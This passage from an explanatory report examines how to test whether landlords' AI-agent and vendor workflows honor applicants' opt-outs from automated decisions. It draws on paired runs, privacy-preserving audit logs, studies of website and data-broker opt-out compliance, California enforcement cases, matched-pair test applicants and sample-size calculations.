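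Fixing the random settings makes runs easier to compare, but irrelevant factors can still affect the results. Bounite and Iklassov tested seven agents on a security benchmark and got identical results when they repeated a run with the same settings. When they changed a random seed that affected only the order in which the agent saw its tools, up to 17% of an agent's results changed. The property manager should therefore keep the other applicants in the same order within each pair, then repeat the test with several orders. Otherwise it might mistake an effect of the order for an effect of Maria's data, or miss an effect of her data that appears only in some orders.

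Crashed runs should also count as inconclusive. In Bounite and Iklassov's experiments, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks when the server rejected every request. Two crashed leasing runs would likewise produce identical, empty rankings.

### What paired runs miss

The test can't detect processing that leaves no visible effect. The vendor could score Maria and discard the result, or an agent could save a note about her that affects nothing until her lease renewal. The property manager can include later runs in the test to look for delayed effects, but can't test every future use.

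An agent might ignore changes in Maria's income but react to an old conviction, so the property manager should vary every part of her file that could affect a decision. Even then, a pass applies only to the values the manager tested. Tschantz and colleagues proved that someone who can only observe a system from outside, without full control of its inputs, can't detect information flows with certainty.

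Vendors may refuse test applications or charge for each one. For testing, the property manager can replace such a vendor with a program that records what it receives and returns a fixed answer. This shows whether the manager's own agents send Maria's data for scoring, but it doesn't test the vendor's system.

Finally, a test in April doesn't prove what happened on March 8. The property manager can connect the two by saving the versions of the model, instructions, tools and gate rules used in each run. If the versions match, the test is good evidence of how the system would have handled Maria's case, and the logs from March 8 are evidence of what it did.

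### Detailed logs and the privacy of the person who refused

Better evidence usually requires more records about Maria. A complete trace could contain her bank statements, the income subagent's working, and the fact that she opted out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that such logs are valuable targets for attackers. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because logs used to hold a company to account can become a form of surveillance.

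Maria's request also affects the other applicants. To show that she was missing from the ranking, the property manager may have to let an auditor see who was in it. Asking the model provider to delete all prompts immediately would protect everyone's data, but would destroy one of the few records that the property manager doesn't write.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered records, access based on a person's role, selective disclosure, and separate retention rules for routine data and evidence. They would judge a design by whether each person can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without receiving irrelevant personal data. In the leasing office, that could mean the following:

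| Layer | Contents | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of handling | Case number, step, time, software version, and whether the gate allowed it | Maria, for her own case, and the auditor |
| Encrypted contents | Prompts, documents and outputs | An auditor investigating a particular step |
| Identity list | Which case number belongs to whom | A few employees |

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a version of the encrypted layer with a separate key for each entry. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can't use them to open the rest. But the protection depends on the operator's cooperation, because a court could demand the key that the software uses to derive all the others in a batch.

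Hashing Maria's income would protect it no better than hashing the registry, since anyone could hash every amount up to $20,000 and look for a match. The software should add a long random value to the income before hashing it and store that value in the encrypted layer.

The property manager can keep the encrypted contents until the complaint period ends, and keep the much smaller proof of handling for longer. After deleting the contents, it can still show which steps the gate allowed, but an auditor can no longer check whether a prompt contained Maria's income without her case number. The property manager should therefore finish any lineage queries Maria has requested before deleting the contents.

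## Testing from the outside whether opt-outs are honored

Regulators, researchers and applicants like Maria usually can't see a company's logs, so they have to send it a request and observe what it does. So far, they have mostly tested two simpler opt-outs: telling a website not to sell one's data, and telling a data broker to stop selling or delete it. Outsiders can observe less in an agent workflow than in either of these cases.

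### Websites that ignore browser signals

In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent GPC signals to 11,708 websites. A site that receives the signal has to tell the advertising companies on its pages that the visitor has opted out. Sites do this with "privacy strings", short codes that those companies can read. Their crawler checked how the strings changed after it sent the signal, and a site passed if all its strings then marked the visitor as opted out.

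Among sites that sold or shared data and used at least one of the four strings the crawler could read, 44% passed in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% (1,620 of 3,566) in April 2024. These percentages exclude about two-thirds of the sites that appeared to sell data, because those sites used none of the four strings. A pass shows only that the site sent the message, not that the advertising companies obeyed it. A property manager that attached Maria's restrictions to every message would pass a similar test even if its vendor still scored her.

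Compliance used to be rarer. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) counted 2,429 sites with an opt-out link on their homepage in November 2022, of which 212 also honored the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal. A year later, 814 sites honored it. California had meanwhile allowed sites to drop the link if they honored the signal, but most sites that dropped the link offered no opt-out at all.

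A 2026 audit by the company webXray checked whether websites kept tracking users after receiving an opt-out signal. PYMNTS reported that thousands of websites failed to honor it. According to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*, Google kept setting cookies even on sites whose consent banners it had certified. WebXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for violations, so it has a reason to find many. But other researchers can repeat the test by sending the signal and recording the browser's traffic.

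They can do this because a web page loads its trackers in the visitor's own browser. But Maria's income data goes from the property manager's server to the vendor's, so nothing on her computer can record the transfer.

### What data brokers answer

Outsiders also can't see how data brokers handle opt-outs, so researchers test them by sending requests. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), Van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues sent opt-out requests to 358 brokers registered in California and deletion requests to 322, mostly between October and December 2025. They made the requests for two fictitious people, partly because a broker that looked up a researcher's real name could have guessed the purpose and changed its behavior.

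Of the brokers that received a deletion request, 70% never reported the result, although California requires them to. Some may have thought the confirmation page after the online form was enough. For opt-outs, 22% of brokers tried to verify the person's identity, which the rules prohibit, and another 39% asked for more information than they seemed to need. Half of those that answered an opt-out request did so within one business day, but 30% took longer than the 15 business days allowed for processing it.

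Brokers responded to 2.5% of the deletion requests by falsely claiming to have deleted data about a person the researchers had invented. Three brokers started sending marketing emails to addresses created for the study. A confirmation from the property manager would therefore be weak evidence that it had honored Maria's opt-out.

The study couldn't show whether the brokers would have stopped selling a real person's data. Van Kempen and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which real people opt out and later request a copy of their data. Many brokers might not answer that request either. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), an earlier test by some of the same researchers, more than 40% of brokers never responded to an access request. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) reviewed the request procedures of 250 brokers and found that over 43% didn't let people exercise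 all their privacy rights, although the brokers that did comply fulfilled most requests.

### How opt-outs broke in California's enforcement cases

California's enforcement cases give more detail about where opt-outs fail, though most ended in settlements, so courts haven't tested the allegations.

Disney's case is the most similar to an agent workflow because each of its opt-out methods reached only some of its systems. Disney agreed in February 2026 to pay $2.75 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the allegations. Disney applied web-form opt-outs to its own advertising platform but kept sharing data with outside advertising companies. A privacy setting or GPC signal affected those companies only for the service or device on which the viewer had used it, even if the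 viewer was logged in.

The complaint emphasized that Disney could recognize the same person across services and devices for advertising. If a property manager can link Maria's old and new applications to check for unpaid rent, it would similarly struggle to explain why it couldn't link her opt-out. Duarte, a lawyer, reports that Disney must now apply a single opt-out request across all its services, devices and outside partners.

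FedEx had a similar problem, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). Its form for privacy requests didn't apply to online trackers, and the cookie controls that were supposed to cover them didn't work properly.

Other companies relied on tools without checking them. In May 2025, the agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178 after alleging that its badly configured privacy portal had failed to process opt-outs for 40 days. An outside company had supplied the portal, but the agency held the retailer responsible. The California Attorney General's Office's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) mentions the $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health website. Unticking a box in Healthline's consent banner was supposed to turn off tracking cookies, but the cookies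 stayed on. Healthline had also assumed, without checking, that its advertising partners had accepted an industry contract with privacy terms.

Regulators found a similar fault at Polaris, a vehicle manufacturer, by using its website. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that CalPrivacy saw the "Decline All" button activate one of Meta's tracking pixels. Polaris paid California $910,986. It paid another $150,000 in the first case under Minnesota's privacy act (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris*, 2026).

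The CPPA (2025), as CalPrivacy was then known, fined Honda $632,500, partly for making it too difficult to opt out. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that Honda's form required eight pieces of information for every type of request. Honda also shared data with advertising companies without proper contractual protections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). Another firm, Kelley Drye, calculates that $382,500 of the fine was for violating the rights of 153 people, at $2,500 each. At that rate, a landlord that ignored 100 opt-outs would owe $250,000.

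Tractor Supply, a retailer, paid $1.35 million in September 2025 after CalPrivacy alleged that it offered no effective way to opt out and had shared data without the required contracts. The investigation began with a complaint from one customer.

Several of these faults could recur in the leasing office:

| Fault | Example in the leasing office | What an applicant might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The opt-out reaches only one system | The form blocks the ranking agent but not the vendor | A message from the vendor about a score |
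| It covers only one account or device | The refusal applies to one flat but not the next | An instant answer to the second application |
| A tool reports success but does nothing | The website confirms an opt-out that never enters the registry | A decision within seconds |
| The company hasn't checked its contract | The vendor has no duty to follow restrictions | Probably nothing |
| The form demands too much | Applicants must give a Social Security number to opt out | The form itself |

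None of these cases concerned automated decisions or AI agents, and CalPrivacy can't enforce section 7221 until the section's duties begin in January 2027. The Dutch fine against Uber did concern automated decisions, but not opt-outs.

Recent orders suggest what a regulator might require of someone who operates agents. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) requires Hertz to test its opt-outs every quarter on its test and live systems, using different browsers and mobile platforms. The agency separately ordered the clothing company Filson to stop selling and sharing data from people's devices until it can certify that it complies. A comparable order could bar a landlord from using software to rank applicants until the landlord's opt-out passed a test.

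### Sending test applicants to the leasing office

To test an agent workflow, a researcher could invent applicants, record an opt-out for each, and have them apply for flats. Each applicant should have an email address and phone number that the researcher uses nowhere else. If an unfamiliar company uses either one, the researcher knows whose data it received. Contact from the screening vendor wouldn't prove a violation, since the vendor might only be collecting references. A message offering to explain the applicant's score would be much stronger evidence.

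The researcher should also vary how and when applicants opt out. Some could opt out on the application form, while others could opt out by email and then apply under a slightly different name. If only the second group gets automated decisions, the office is probably failing to match applicants to the registry. A third group could opt out an hour after applying, to test whether the office can stop a run already in progress.

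### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two applicants who differ in only one respect. In the simplest version, both have the same income and equally good references, but only one has opted out. If, across many pairs, the applicants who opted out wait longer or get fewer viewings, the landlord may be treating them worse for opting out. The pairs show less about whether the landlord honored the opt-outs, because a manager and a scoring program may both favor the same applicant.

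Comparing how different people are treated has already exposed automated price differences. The California Attorney General's Office cites a 2025 Consumer Reports investigation, which found that some grocery prices on Instacart differed by as much as 23% between customers. Instacart has since said that it no longer offers the technology that let grocers charge different prices for the same item at the same time. Prices are easy to compare because every customer sees one, but tenant rejections are harder to compare because the tenant sees only a letter and the rejection could have many reasons.

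A better test uses a weakness in the software that a human reader wouldn't share. Suppose researchers find that the vendor's scoring program can't read handwritten references and treats them as missing. They could send four groups of applicants, one for each combination of opt-out or no opt-out and typed or handwritten references. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group that gets a viewing.

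| Applicants | Typed reference | Handwritten reference |
|---|---|---|
| No opt-out | 80% | 30% |
| Opted out, and the office honors it | 80% | 80% |
| Opted out, and the office ignores it | 80% | 30% |

About 20 applicants in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference this large. The test would also catch a manager who relied on an automated summary that left the reference out. But the researchers have to find a suitable weakness first, and the vendor may fix it before they finish. They should also spread the applicants across different flats, since unusually similar files in one batch would attract attention and compete with one another.

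Even then, the researchers can't hold the other applicants constant the way the property manager can when it runs the workflow twice. Ben might get a viewing on Monday and be rejected on Tuesday because better applicants applied. Assigning applicants to flats at random prevents such differences from consistently favoring one group.

### Response times and explanations

A very fast decision can show that nobody read an application. If reading Maria's application takes 20 minutes and a rejection arrives 90 seconds after she submits it, software almost certainly decided. The researcher should first rule out an innocent explanation, such as the flat having already gone to someone else.

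A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because software can rank an applicant in seconds and wait two days to send the letter. An office might also have a good reason to delay its letters, such as leaving time for late opt-outs. Researchers can still look for patterns over many applications. If people who opted out receive rejections at 3 a.m. as often as everyone else, the office should have to explain who reviewed their applications.

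California's ADMT rules also let applicants ask how a business used the technology in a decision about them. If the property manager tells an opted-out applicant that a score of 583 counted against her, it has admitted a violation. If it says one of its managers made the decision, the researcher still needs other evidence.

The explanation might also contradict the file. If the letter gives "no reference supplied" as the reason but the file contains a handwritten reference, that suggests nobody opened the file. An accurate explanation is weaker evidence of human review than it used to be, because a language model can write a paragraph about the applicant's references after another program has made the decision. Invented applicants may not get an explanation, since the business has to verify a person's identity before answering this kind of request.

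### How many tests are enough

If an office fails to honor a share f of opt-outs, and each test reveals such a failure, the probability of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of f with 95% confidence, the researcher needs enough tests to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, which is why a simulated leasing office needs about 300 runs. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Dividing three by the number of tests without a failure gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. If one test fails, the researcher needs about 475 tests in total to support the 1% limit.

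Tests from the outside need larger numbers because they miss many violations. Suppose the office ignores an opt-out but delays its letter and gives a plausible explanation, so a test reveals only one violation in five. Each limit then takes about five times as many tests:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed if every violation is visible | Tests needed if one in five is visible |
|---|---|---|
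| 5% | 60 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

No leasing office receives enough applications to hide 3,000 fake ones, so researchers would have to spread them across many landlords. But those landlords may use the same screening vendor. If its software ignores the restriction field, the same fault can appear at every client, so the tests aren't independent.

Suppose researchers run 300 tests on landlords that together use ten vendors, with 30 tests for each vendor. If each vendor either honors every opt-out or ignores them all, the sample size is effectively ten, not 300. If the researchers chose the vendors at random and found no failures, they could conclude only that fewer than about 26% of vendors are faulty. They should therefore include as many vendors as possible and report the results for each one.

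Shared vendors also make faults easier to correct. Hausladen and colleagues recommend that regulators focus on big web publishers because they tend to use the same privacy strings on all their sites, so one correction can improve many. A regulator that got a large screening vendor to honor restrictions could likewise protect applicants at hundreds of landlords.

### The limits of fake applications

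Inventing a person for a rental application may be unlawful. A researcher who submits forged bank statements could be accused of fraud even if they never intended to rent the flat. American law gives housing testers some protection. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information about available homes because of her race could sue under the Fair Housing Act. But that case was about discrimination and didn't permit researchers to forge documents.

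Fake applicants are also easier to detect than fake customers of a data broker because they have no credit history and no former landlord or employer who can be contacted. Van Kempen and colleagues refused to invent Social Security numbers or identity documents, and they excluded more than 80 brokers that asked for too much personal information. A similar study of landlords would have to exclude those that require such documents. A landlord that recognized the test could also send the fake applications to a manager while letting software decide all the others.

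The tests can harm real people too. If staff spend 20 minutes on each file, 300 applications take 100 hours of their time. A convincing fake applicant could also displace someone who needs the flat, so researchers should withdraw each application before the landlord makes an offer. They could avoid most of these problems by recruiting real home seekers and asking them to share their letters and response times. But researchers couldn't set the volunteers' incomes or references, and it would take a long time to find 300 who had opted out.

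Violations are hardest to detect when a person signs off on the decision. If a manager approves whatever the ranking agent recommends, the applicant still receives a letter from a real employee during office hours. The handwritten-reference test might show that software influenced the result, but it can't show how long the manager spent on the file or whether the manager had the authority to disagree. A regulator can demand records of when the manager opened each file and what was on the screen, and can question the manager.
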